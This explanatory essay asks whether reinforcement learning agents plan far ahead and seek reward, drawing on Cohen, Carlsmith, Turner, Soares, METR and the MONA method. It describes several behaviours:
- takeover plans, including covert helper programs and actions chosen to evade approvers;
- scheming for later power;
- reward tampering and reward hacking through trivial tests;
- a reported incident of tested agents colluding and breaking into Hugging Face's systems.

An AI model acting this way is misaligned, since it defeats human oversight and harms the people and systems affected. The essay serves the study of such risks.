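In the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen lists and defends the six assumptions of the 2022 argument.

The first assumption is that a sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about an unknown environment at least as well as a person does. For example, an agent could hardly outperform a human therapist without good hypotheses about why a patient is depressed. Cohen also imagines an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to work out early on what earns reward in each game. Some researchers reply that trained agents may not aim at reward at all.

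The second assumption is that the agent probably understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on them. Cohen doesn't consider this inevitable, because he has designed an agent that violates it, but he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it.

The third is that the agent has no strong built-in bias against the proximal model. Cohen thinks a chess program would have such a bias, because "Reward comes from winning at chess" is a much simpler idea than "I am on Earth, and a computer here records whether I have won a simulated game". An agent that works in the real world needs to understand cameras and computers anyway, so the proximal model adds little complexity. Engineers could keep an agent in a toy world and apply its solutions outside, as they do with AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. But Cohen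 expects very advanced agents to be better than people at finding such toy problems, which would leave operators little reason to confine them to one.

The fourth assumption is that the agent can test the two models without giving up much. Cohen argues that anyone who denies this has to show that no such test exists, which is difficult when the agent may be more inventive than its operators. The fifth is that if no conceivable theoretical argument rules out an achievement, it is probably possible for an agent with a rich enough set of actions. Here the achievement is lasting control over the reward. The sixth is that an advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in any winnable game, including a contest with people over resources and infrastructure.

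In the table, Cohen is the source for the view that the chess program fails the third assumption, and one of the podcast hosts raised the doubt about whether the program could run a test. Most of the other entries follow from the wording of the assumptions.

| Assumption | Chess program | Effect of a short horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Forms good hypotheses about an unknown environment | Doesn't apply, since it has the rules | None |
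| 2. Weighs the costs and benefits of learning | May hold, but there is little to test | Still holds, but a rational agent tests less |
| 3. No strong bias against the proximal model | Fails | None |
| 4. A cheap test exists | Doubtful, with about 20 possible moves | Weakens it, because a test uses up more of the time that counts |
| 5. What theory can't rule out is probably possible | Fails, since legal moves aren't a rich set of actions | May fail if the agent is also sealed off until its episode ends |
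| 6. Beats weaker agents | Holds only at chess | None |

The horizon affects the fourth assumption. Suppose the box always shows 0.6, the test takes three steps without reward, and the agent gives the proximal model a 1 per cent chance of being right. If the model is right and nobody interferes, the agent can hold up a 1 after the test and gain an extra 0.4 points per step. The agent loses about 1.8 points by running the test. Before subtracting this loss, the expected gain is about 0.4 points at γ = 0.99 and about 4 points at γ = 0.999, so only the more far-sighted agent should run the test.

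Cohen wrote the essay for a prize contest on the risks of AI and gave a probability for each step. With deliberately over-optimistic estimates, he put humanity's chance of surviving the development of very advanced AI at no more than 61 per cent. Ten of those percentage points come from the possibility that at least one assumption fails for every dangerously advanced agent that developers build without trying to avoid the problem. These figures are one researcher's judgements, and readers who doubt a single assumption could reach a very different total.

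### When removing people raises the return

If an agent holds up a piece of paper, its operators will notice and take the paper away or switch the agent off. Cohen therefore thinks anything less than taking over the world would be a poor way to maximise long-term reward. The 2024 *Science* article applies this reasoning to reinforcement learning agents in general, including one whose reward is the money it earns on an online shop. The blog post *Existential risks from AI?* (2024) quotes the article's warning that a sufficiently capable agent "could take control of its rewards". People who can withhold reward threaten such an agent's plan, so it has an incentive to remove them from the process.

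The strength of this incentive depends on the agent's horizon. Suppose an agent with discount factor γ earns 1 point per step, and at each later step there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that people stop its reward for good. Its expected return is 1/(1 − 0.9999γ), compared with 1/(1 − γ) if nobody could intervene. Suppose also that the agent can try to take control immediately, that the attempt takes no time, and that failure ends its reward forever.

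| γ | Return if people can stop the reward | Return if nobody can | Chance of success above which trying pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.99 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 0.99 | 99.0 | 100 | 99.0% |
| 0.999 | 909 | 1,000 | 90.9% |
| 0.9999 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50.0% |

At γ = 0.9, people hardly threaten the agent's return, so it should try to take control only if it is almost certain to succeed. At γ = 0.9999, it should try if its chances are better than even. If people were more likely to intervene, it should try even at lower chances of success. A far-sighted agent that is too weak to succeed should leave people in charge, so its good behaviour is little evidence of what it would do with more ability.

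A plan to take control doesn't have to depend on the agent staying switched on. Cohen describes an agent that secretly starts a second program to gain power and secure the first agent's reward. Failing as soon as someone unplugged the original agent would be an unnecessary weakness, which a more competent plan would avoid. He also doubts that having a person approve every action would help much, because an agent planning to take over already needs actions that don't look suspicious.

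One of the podcast hosts suggested that an agent able to build a defence against comets could just rewrite its own code to record a high reward. Cohen replied that the agent judges every action by its present criterion, the number the camera sees, and changing the code doesn't raise that number. The host wasn't persuaded, since editing a line of code seems much easier than taking over the world. If the criterion were the number stored in the agent's memory, editing that number would satisfy it, but the agent would still have a reason to protect the computer from people.

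### Tampering with the function or with its input

*Reward tampering* means raising the recorded reward by interfering with the process that produces it, without doing the intended task. In *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote the box-and-camera argument, use diagrams like those in *Agent Incentives* to study when an agent has an incentive to tamper.

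An agent could tamper with the reward function, the rule that turns observations into reward, for example by rewriting the program that reads the camera's picture. It could also tamper with the observations that go into the function, for example by holding up the piece of paper. One proposed design judges every plan by the current reward function. A plan to replace that function with one that gives more reward then gains nothing, because the agent doesn't use the new function to rank its plans.

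Cohen objects that such an agent would still tamper with the input. It could create other agents that gain power and feed it whatever observations score highest under the present function. Everitt and colleagues also propose a solution to this problem, but Cohen says it works only if the agent already knows its environment, which an agent in the real world doesn't. He also thinks that tampering with the function is not a real problem for agents that plan with a model. If the designers give an agent its reward function directly, the agent doesn't need to learn a model of the function, so it doesn't know that its actions could change the function.

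### From useful means to actual aims

Philosophers discuss these arguments under the name *instrumental convergence*, the idea that the same means serve a wide range of goals. Nick Bostrom influentially argued that certain means would raise an agent's chances of reaching many different goals, and that many intelligent agents will therefore probably pursue them. The second claim doesn't automatically follow from the first. A pilot's licence would help with many people's plans, but most people never get one because it takes too much time and money.

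Turner and colleagues' theorem supports the first claim, within its conditions. A long-term planning agent comes closer than most to satisfying the second because it chooses plans by their expected results, but even this agent should pass up power that would lose more reward than it brings. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) argues that the leading theorems, including Turner and colleagues', face five challenges. He asks how far such theorems bear on whether AI may soon threaten humanity's existence.

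In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to ask what rational agents with randomly selected desires would tend to choose. He finds that they would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance and choices that preserve their desires. This partly supports Bostrom, and the bias against chance matches Cohen's example of an agent that goes to great lengths to make its reward slightly more certain. But a bias only makes some choices more likely than others, and the choices that leave less to chance can include buying insurance as well as overthrowing a government.

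The bias towards preserving desires is disputed. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Rhyss, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. This may make little practical difference for long-term planning agents, because they rank plans by how well they serve their present goal. A plan that includes dropping that goal will usually serve it badly, whether or not dropping it would be irrational.

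Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. For a reinforcement learning agent, an action promotes the objective if it raises expected return. The lack of an account is a more serious problem for a system with a vague goal such as "make people happier".

Tarsney (2025) concludes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that the claim about power contains an element of truth but may be of limited use for prediction, because an agent's options can't always be ranked by power. Suppose one option gives the robot control of the charging dock and another gives it control of the front door. Each lets it do things the other doesn't, so which one it should prefer depends on its goal. The comparison is easier when one state can lead to everything another can. Turner and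 colleagues prove that, as γ approaches 1, a state has at least as much power as any state the agent can reach from it. A running agent can usually let itself be shut down later, but one that has been shut down for good can't restart itself, so those two options can be ranked by power.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne raise the possibility that an AI might want power, but not strongly enough to destroy humanity, just as a state can seek power without wiping out every competitor, partly because it gives some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. They are sympathetic to this idea and say that the exact force of instrumental convergence is still under investigation. The idea applies best to agents with several goals. The agent in the box-and-camera example has only one, and after its experiment it gives no weight to people's welfare unless that affects what the camera sees. This is why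 its inventors write, in an article that The Decoder republished, that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

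## Does training on long-run reward produce agents that plan far ahead?

The plan with the highest expected return may be one that no trained network ever makes. Whether a network comes to make it depends on what training strengthens. In the simplest reinforcement learning methods, called *policy gradients*, the agent runs through an episode. For each action it took, the training program then changes the weights by

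α × (G − b) × ∇ log π(a | o)

Here π(a | o) is the probability that the policy gave to action a after observation o, and ∇ log π(a | o) is the direction to move the weights to raise that probability. G is the return that followed the action, b is the return the agent usually gets from that point, and α is a small number that sets the size of the change. The update makes an action more likely if the return that followed was higher than usual, and less likely if it was lower.

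Suppose the robot vacuum cleaner happens to drive to its dock with a quarter of its battery left, and finishes the morning 40 points above its usual total. The drive earned nothing, but the update makes docking when the battery is low more likely. With γ = 0, G would have included only the reward for the drive, which is less than cleaning would have earned, so the same update rule would have made docking less likely.

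The formula for long-run reward has no term for foresight, and a fixed habit can earn as much reward as a plan. If the flat never changes, a cleaning robot that always docks at half past ten does as well as one that forecasts its battery level. But when the furniture, the dirt and the state of the battery differ every morning, the habit sometimes fails. A network that predicts how long its charge will last then earns more on average, so training favours forecasting. The incentive to plan therefore comes from varied tasks as well as from a long horizon.

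### Why distant results teach slowly

An action's effect on the return is mixed with the effects of everything else that happens in the episode. Working out how much each action contributed is called *credit assignment*, and it gets harder as the delay between an action and its effects grows.

Suppose a precaution adds 1 point of reward h steps later, and the reward at each step until then varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1. The total reward over those steps has a standard deviation of √h. The learner needs about 8h episodes with the precaution and 8h without it for the benefit to be twice the typical error in measuring it.

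| Delay before the benefit | Episodes needed | Total steps of experience |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 160 | 1,600 |
| 100 steps | 1,600 | 160,000 |
| 1,000 steps | 16,000 | 16 million |

A delay ten times as long therefore takes a hundred times as much experience to learn from. Most practical systems reduce the noise by learning to estimate the return from each situation. A robot with a good estimate of the return that follows a full battery can credit the drive to the dock as soon as the battery is full, without waiting for noon. But it has to learn that estimate from the same noisy returns, and the estimate is least reliable in situations the robot has rarely seen.

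Training also can't strengthen a plan that the agent never tries, and how often the agent completes a long plan depends heavily on the skill it already has. With four possible actions at each step, an agent that acts at random carries out a particular sequence of 10 actions about once in a million attempts, and a particular sequence of 20 about once in a trillion. An agent that already gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes all 20 in about 12 per cent of attempts. A language model that has learned from human text, which includes many written plans, starts much closer to the 90 per cent case than a network with random weights does.

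Finally, the return includes only the reward received before the episode ends. If the robot's episode stops at noon and the program adds no estimate of later reward, a trick that keeps the flat clean all afternoon gets no credit for that.

### Plans inside a Sokoban player

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze but can't pull them, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues looked for plans inside a network that had learned the game by reinforcement over 250 million moves. The network had no built-in search procedure or model of the game. It has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. Earlier researchers had found that such networks solve more puzzles when given extra time to compute. This suggests planning,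 but complicated rules of thumb might have produced the same result.

Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They trained linear probes, simple formulas that read a property off a network's internal numbers, to predict whether a box would later leave a given square and in which direction. Other probes predicted the agent's own route. Both did far better than probes given only the board. Across the board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes dropped a short route that turned out to be blocked and built a longer one. Such examples are the main evidence that the network evaluates its plans.

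There is stronger evidence that it acts on them. The researchers built levels where the agent could take a short path or a long one and normally took the short one. They then changed the agent's internal numbers to mark the short path as unused and point to the start of the long one. The agent took the long path in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the layer changed, against 28 to 34 per cent for random changes of similar size, although results varied widely from one random change to another. When the researchers tried to redirect a box instead, they succeeded in 56 to 81 per cent of cases, against 4 to 32 per cent for random changes.

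The plans also appeared during training at about the same time as the benefit from extra computation. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network after every million moves for the first 50 million. The more accurately the probes could read a copy's plan, the more additional puzzles that copy solved when made to stand still for five steps before starting.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examines another network of the same design and reads its plans without probes. The network stores its working memory in 96 grids of numbers, each laid out like the board. In 59 of these, a high number on a square means roughly that a box or the agent will later leave that square in a particular direction. Some grids predict moves more than ten steps ahead, up to the end of the episode. When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions,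 a long-range grid stores the second push until the first is over.

To test what these grids do, the researchers erased what each had stored from the previous step and let the network recompute it from the current board. Erasing all 59 planning grids lowered the share of solved puzzles by 57.6 per cent, while erasing the other 37 grids lowered it by 10.5 per cent. Erasing a random 37 of the planning grids still lowered it by 41.3 per cent, so the number of grids erased doesn't fully explain the difference. The researchers also found the weights that extend a route square by square, which encode how each push changes a box's position. The network had therefore learned part of a model of the game, although its training was model-free. When they strengthened these weights by a factor of 1.4, a network trained only on 10-by-10 boards solved a 40-by-40 level. They found similar structures in four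 other networks.

These experiments show that reward alone can produce real planning. But Sokoban is a favourable case, because the agent sees the whole board, nothing happens by chance, every level calls for a new plan, and the network's memory has the same layout as the maze. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a small version of Pac-Man and in a network of a different design, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. The Sokoban network's plans, like a chess engine's, cover only the game.

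### Longer plans in a language model

Language models can write down their plans, which makes the plans easier to count. In *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning*, Deng, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to decide at each turn whether to make a plan. Each plan lists proposed actions and their predicted results. They taught the model this format with 10,787 examples, then used reinforcement learning to train it on questions in mathematics, science, data analysis and web research. The model could search the web, read pages and run short programs. The reward depended on a correct final answer and a correct format, not on the length of the plans.

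Reinforcement made the average plan 22.8 per cent longer, while the share of turns with a plan rose by only 2 percentage points. The gain was largest in science, at 32.7 per cent, and smallest in web research, at 20.9 per cent, where results are harder to predict. This is the direction one would expect if reward for the final result favours foresight. But the plans remained short:

| Turns with | Before reinforcement | After reinforcement |
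|---|---|---|
| No plan | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| A one-step plan | 79.1% | 71.5% |
| A plan of two or more steps | 5.3% | 14.9% |

One step in a plan can stand for several actions or for part of one, so the table doesn't show how many actions ahead the model planned. The model had also learned to write plans before reinforcement learning began, and the examples for web research contained plans of at most two steps. The result therefore shows that reinforcement learning lengthened the plans of a model that already wrote them, but it is weak evidence about whether reinforcement learning would have taught the model to plan.

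It is also unclear how much the model relies on the plans it writes. The Sokoban researchers altered plans to see whether the actions changed, but Deng and colleagues didn't. When they replaced the plans' structure of actions and predicted results with ordinary text in the first stage of training, the share of correct answers fell only from 66.6 to 65.2 per cent. When they instead removed the model's free-form reasoning, the share fell to 46.8 per cent.

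The same study shows that longer thinking isn't the same as longer planning. The researchers gave two versions of a smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, 400 rounds of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. One version had already learned the planning format, and the other reasoned freely. The free reasoner wrote more and more, but its accuracy peaked at round 200 and then declined. By the end it got 47.6 per cent of answers right, compared with 56.2 per cent for the planner, which used about a third fewer tokens.

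### Can a goal outlast the episode?

A learner that gets reward only within an episode might still end up with a goal that extends beyond it. Joe Carlsmith discusses this in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might behave well in training in order to gain power later. He distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The *intuitive episode* is whatever unit the designers call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation. The *incentivized episode* is the period over which training penalises a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. If training runs from January through June, the incentivized episode may be much shorter than six months, but it can't be longer, because results after June never affect the weights.

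Training can favour behaviour that earns less reward in the long run. Carlsmith imagines an agent that can either take 1 point for itself each day or give 10 points to the next day's agent. Over 100 days, an agent that always gives collects 990 points and one that always takes collects 100. But on any single day, taking earns one point more than giving, whatever happened the day before. An update that compares actions within a day therefore favours taking, which makes the day the incentivized episode as well as the intuitive one. Simple policy-gradient learners behaved this way in experiments by Krueger and colleagues.

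Carlsmith isn't sure this always holds. Suppose the agent can't tell whether the previous day's agent gave it anything, and training strengthens whatever preceded a better reward than expected. If the agent expects about 5 points, every day that begins with a gift brings more reward than expected, and the agents that have such days are mostly the ones that give. Training may then strengthen giving to some extent. Selection between agents can also favour giving, as Krueger and colleagues found with population-based training. Carlsmith thinks this selection may be much weaker than the pressure from the updates themselves, and he recommends examining the details of each training process.

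Even when training gives a model no incentive to care about what happens after an episode, it can still allow goals that extend past it. Suppose designers reward a model for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes. A model with the goal "collect coins in the next ten minutes" and one with the goal "collect coins for all time" may behave identically if nothing in training forces a choice between coins now and coins later. Both would then earn the same reward, so which goal the model ends up with would depend on something else, such as which one the network represents more easily. One argument for expecting the longer goal is that goals don't have time limits by default, and making a model indifferent to everything after a certain point may take extra work. Evolution is a partial precedent, since it has run for only a few billion years, yet some people care about what happens in a trillion.

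Designers may also try to give a model long-range goals while training it on short episodes. For example, they could reward it today for decisions they expect to raise their company's profit in ten years. The model might learn to please the people who judge it or, if they judge well enough, to pursue the profit.

Designers can test whether a model's goal extends too far into the future by creating situations where pursuing such a goal loses reward. For instance, they can let the model give up coins now for coins tomorrow. This works as long as the model doesn't recognise the test. A model that understands its training and cares about coins for all time has a reason to take the coins now, because a low score would lead the training program to change the model's goal. Carlsmith calls such a model a *schemer* if it seeks a high score as a way to gain power later. To scheme, a model must understand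 the training process, have a goal that extends beyond the episode, and believe that scoring well now will serve that goal. In 2023, Carlsmith knew of no AI system in which scheming had arisen naturally.

Even if its designers had set a horizon of ten minutes, a model that came to care about coins for all time would choose plans by their long-range results. An inspector who read only the design documents would miss this long-range planning.

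### Is reward what the agent aims at?

The box-and-camera argument assumes an agent that tries to find out what its reward depends on and then maximises that reward. Alexander Turner, whose theorem about keeping options open appeared earlier, disputes that training normally produces such agents. In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argues that reward changes a network, but that the network does not necessarily pursue it.

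His example is a robot whose trainers press a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to it, such as recognising rubbish and moving towards the bin. Later the robot learns that the button has this effect. It could press the button itself, but none of its trained computations is aimed at getting the button pressed. If it picks plans by how much rubbish ends up in bins, pressing the button would be a bad plan, because the press would train it to press the button more and it would then put less rubbish in bins.

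Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that seek reward, because training also selects for everything that always comes with reward. If every press of the reward button follows rubbish going into a bin, training favours an interest in full bins just as strongly as an interest in the button. He adds that evolution selected for reproduction but produced people who use contraception.

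A Hear This Idea host put this view to Cohen with an analogy. Instead of training a dog with treats, a breeder could pick the best performer from each litter. The dogs never learn that they are being selected, so they have no reason to aim for it.

Cohen replies with his earlier example of an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another. It can't know whether the goal of a new game is to collect coins, cover distance or survive, so it has to treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence about what to do. In Cohen's view, an agent that uses an observation this way is maximising reward, whatever one calls it. The observation also has a physical cause that the agent may be able to control. For example, an assistant might have learned to aim to hear its user say "perfect, that's great". It has no concept of reward, but it could still achieve its aim by interfering with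 the microphone.

Cohen thinks part of the dispute is about wording. Where others say a program "just wants to win at chess", he says it believes reward comes only from winning at chess. He prefers his wording because it makes clear how strong a built-in bias the program needs to ignore every other explanation of its past rewards. He also asks whether a system could collect far more reward than any person without trying to.

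Cohen argues that evolution is a slow, crude optimiser that hasn't finished shaping humans. It also responds only to events that really happen, and sperm banks haven't existed for long enough to affect human instincts. A reinforcement learner with a model of the world can practise on imagined situations, so its designers can correct a habit that would fail in a new setting before that setting arises. Cohen expects future algorithms to be much faster than evolution at discarding policies that miss out on reward.

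Cohen gives a similar answer about agents that learn the wrong goal. Suppose an agent has always earned reward for reaching a star at the right-hand edge of the screen. If the star moves to the left and the agent keeps running to the right, it has failed to consider that the reward might come from reaching the star. Cohen thinks a capable agent would act on the more plausible explanation and change course at once if no reward came. He concedes that this may be impossible for an agent that no longer receives reward after its release.

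Whether an agent maximises reward also depends on how it chooses its actions. Turner's essay concerns model-free methods such as policy gradients. In a discussion of the essay *many arguments for ai x risk are wrong*, a commenter pointed out that programs that search possible futures for the highest reward maximise it directly. AlphaGo-style programs also use the results of their search to improve their learned rules of thumb. The commenter expects advanced AI to develop in this direction and sees most of the danger there. Turner agreed with several of these points, and his essay had already granted that AIXI, a theoretical agent that no real computer could run, maximises reward.

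Turner has since revised one part of his case. In 2022 he argued that thoughts about reward would rarely occur early in training, so training would not strengthen them. In a 2025 note, he wrote that he had not appreciated how learning from human text changes this. A language model is trained on text about rewards and ratings before reinforcement learning begins, so training from human feedback may well strengthen such thoughts. He now says experiments will have to settle the question.

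Turner's argument is about which goal an agent's plans serve, not how far ahead the agent plans. An agent that wants full bins for the next ten years is as much a long-term planning agent as one that wants reward for ten years. That agent could still gain by taking control of the button, to stop anyone from retraining it to want something else.

### Does success on long tasks require wanting something?

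Nate Soares argues that long-range ability and goals develop together, regardless of the details of training. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, he defines "wanting" by behaviour alone. A system wants an outcome if it reaches that outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples. But if a blender spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might reasonably say it wanted to, without claiming that it felt anything.

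Soares then argues that a long project in the real world keeps running into surprises. A system that switched to a new target after each surprise would rarely finish, so one that does finish must keep returning to the same target. He thinks it would be a contradiction, or at least extremely surprising, for AI to succeed at such projects without more of this behaviour. He adds, with less argument, that the target need not be the one the designers trained for. If it isn't, the system would treat their attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

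Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of reinforcement learning from human feedback, objected in the comments on Soares's essay that a system may be very good at working out which action would maximise X, and equally good when someone replaces X with Y. A language model given a task will suggest ways around obstacles, so by Soares's definition it already wants things, but its users can change what it wants by giving it a different instruction. Arguments for danger depend on wants that people can't control or test for, and Christiano thinks Soares moves from the harmless meaning of "want" to the dangerous one without justifying the step.

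Christiano thought that a system which gets high reward in many different settings is particularly likely to want reward, or something that regularly goes with it, so he didn't conclude that training is harmless. He expected the tendency to want these things to grow with competence in general, and saw no special connection to long tasks.

Another commenter questioned whether an AI must want long-range outcomes to achieve them. Suppose people train an AI on a six-month project by reviewing each hour of its work and rating how well it seems to advance the project. The AI might aim only for a good rating for the current hour, and the project could still advance. Someone replied that companies work like this because their employees want to satisfy their bosses. The commenter agreed that this involves wanting something, but pointed out that the want need not extend beyond the next review.

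Soares calls his claim almost a tautology, and it nearly is under his definition of wanting, by which anything that reliably reaches a distant outcome despite obstacles wants that outcome. The definition doesn't specify whether the want is in the network or in the larger system of instructions, reviews and software around it, or whether it survives a change of instructions. A well-controlled assistant that gets a new task halfway through a long project switches to it, whereas the system Soares fears would treat the new task as an obstacle to the old one.

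### How far do current agents fit the definition?

Models that developers reward for finishing long tasks fit the 2024 definition by design. How far ahead they plan is harder to establish. The best-known measure of progress on long tasks is the *time horizon* used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. "Time Horizon 1.1" (METR, January 2026) put it at 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for the later Claude Opus 4.5, though a correction in March lowered the values of recent models by up to 20 per cent. "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models" (METR, May 2026) gave at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but METR warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

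This horizon differs from the three distances described at the start, which are how far ahead the objective counts reward, how long the training episodes last and how many steps the model looks ahead. A person might need 16 hours to correct 1,000 similar errors in a program, but a model could do the same job by fixing whichever error comes next. A chess problem that takes a person ten minutes may require a plan of a dozen moves. A longer time horizon shows that a model can keep a task on course for longer, which is the ability Soares connects with wanting. It doesn't show whether the model follows a long plan or renews a short one at every turn, as Deng and colleagues' model mostly did.

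A different sort of evidence comes from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing on computer security tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to METR's "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." (August 2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

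The incident shows that current agents can pursue an aim through many intermediate steps, divide up the work and cross boundaries that their operators meant to enforce. Their interest in the scoring also resembles Cohen's prediction that an agent will investigate where its reward comes from. But the desire for a high score in the current evaluation would be enough to explain everything METR describes. Agents with goals beyond the evaluation might have accepted a lower score for a later advantage, such as access that would last after the test, but nothing in METR's conclusion about their motive suggests that these agents did so.

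Christiano draws a more alarming conclusion in the Hinton Lectures, a public series on AI safety that he gave in November 2026. By then he had led AI safety work for the US government and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he was speaking for himself. According to the summary that opens the version he published with Wiblin, today's training methods produce models that want high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. The summary compares the Hugging Face incident to an attempted takeover, except that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take full control.

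In the first lecture, Christiano says there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. If developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he would put the chance at about 50%. He stresses that these estimates are his personal judgement and that no quantitative model supports them.

Turner's account suggests a less alarming reading of the same behaviour. Training on security tasks rewards agents for probing any system they can reach, so the agents at Hugging Face may have probed out of strong habit, with no interest in the score. Cheating could likewise be a collection of tricks that happened to earn reward in training. The two kinds of agent would behave differently in unfamiliar situations. An agent with a habit of probing would keep probing when it no longer affected the score, while an agent that wanted the score would stop, or would find a new method when the old tricks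 failed.

Even if Christiano is right that models want high scores, they need not plan years ahead. Carlsmith warns against assuming too quickly that a model that wants reward in the present episode wants reward for all time. He also notes that a model whose goals end with the episode may still deceive people to gain power, especially if the episode is long. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, so agents that cared about nothing after their evaluation could still have had a reason to carry it out.

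## Can an agent be useful if it plans only a short way ahead?

A shorter horizon protects people only against plans that take longer than the horizon. It also rules out useful plans that take that long, unless someone else does the long-range planning.

The simplest way to shorten the horizon is to lower γ or to count reward only for a fixed number of steps. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes an agent with a fixed look-ahead. It runs indefinitely, but at each step it picks the action that would be best in an imagined world that ends N steps later. Holtman calls this counterfactual planning because the designers deliberately make the imagined world differ from the real one.

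An agent that plans only N steps ahead never develops a capability for the sake of benefits that come later than that. Holtman expects this to make its actions easier to oversee, because people have fewer long-range purposes to guess at. Designers also have less to get right in the reward function, since a mistake about events in the far future has no immediate effect on safety. If people had to fight the agent, they could exploit its failure to plan beyond N steps.

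An agent with a fixed look-ahead of N steps ignores all later rewards, however large, whereas discounting only reduces their weight. It can therefore also pass up useful investments. The robot vacuum cleaner described earlier can earn 0.5 points a step without a map, or spend k steps mapping the flat and earn 1 point a step afterwards. If it looks 100 steps ahead, cleaning at once brings 50 points and mapping first brings 100 − k, so it maps the flat only if that takes fewer than 50 steps. If mapping takes 60 steps, the robot never starts. Its look-ahead moves forward with it, so it makes the same choice at every step and keeps earning 0.5 points a step instead of the 1 point it could earn with a map.

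A short planning horizon still allows harmful plans that take only a few steps. Holtman treats the short horizon as one safety layer among several. Another of his agents plans as if its stop button did nothing, so it has no direct reason to guard the button. But Holtman points out that an agent rewarded for making paperclips might calculate that it could threaten people into helping, and that the threats would work better if it first blocked access to the button. A horizon of N steps would rule out that plan only if the threats took more than N steps to bring in paperclips.

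### Letting an overseer look ahead

*MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) keeps the agent short-sighted and has an overseer judge where its actions lead.

Training deals with one action at a time. The agent acts, and the environment returns an immediate reward, rᴵ. An overseer, who may be a person or another AI model, then estimates how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task, without seeing what follows from it. This estimate is the approval, rᴬ. The training program strengthens or weakens the action according to

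rᴵ + rᴬ

and nothing else. Ordinary reinforcement learning would instead add the discounted rewards from all the later steps.

The method targets *multi-step reward hacks*, undesired strategies that earn a high return and need at least two steps, none of which would be enough by itself. For example, the robot vacuum cleaner earns nothing for tipping over the plant pot but a lot for vacuuming up the soil. Ordinary training reinforces the tipping because it leads to the reward for the soil. Under MONA, tipping the pot earns only the overseer's approval, and an overseer who sees no point in it gives none, even without working out that the robot is after the soil. Driving to the dock with a low battery also earns no immediate reward, but the overseer approves because they know why it helps.

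Farquhar and colleagues state the difference as a theorem about incentives. Let aᵢ be the action at step i, sᵢ the situation it produces, and T the last step. An agent has a *control incentive* on something if controlling it would be a way to raise the agent's score. When taking action aᵢ:

- an ordinary agent has a control incentive on every situation sᵢ, …, sⱼ, …, s_T and every reward rᵢ, …, r_T;
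- a MONA agent has one on sᵢ, on the immediate reward and on the approval, but not on any later situation or reward.

The proof uses a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. An agent has a control incentive on something exactly when a path of arrows leads from its action through that thing to a quantity that counts in the score. In ordinary training, such paths run from the action through later situations to later rewards. Under MONA, the later rewards don't count for this action, so those paths create no control incentive.

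The overseer's approval counts, so the agent still has an incentive to make an action look more promising than it is. The theorem also covers only the behavior that training rewards. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model might pursue multi-step hacks for other reasons, for instance because its developers gave it a character inclined to do so.

### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

Experiments in three settings compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning to see whether the missing incentive changes behaviour. Both agents got the same rewards in each setting, but only ordinary training passed later rewards back to earlier actions.

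In the programming task, the agent, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model, wrote ten tests for a problem and then wrote a program to solve it. Another copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The agent then earned reward according to how many of its own tests its program passed. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement in training. They believe this instruction affected learning in subtle ways.

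The agent with ordinary training learned to write correct tests that were trivial to pass, such as tests that all had the same answer. On average over ten runs, it earned more reward than the MONA agent, but its programs did worse on a separate set of thorough tests. Both agents tried easy tests during training, but only ordinary training rewarded the agent for having written them.

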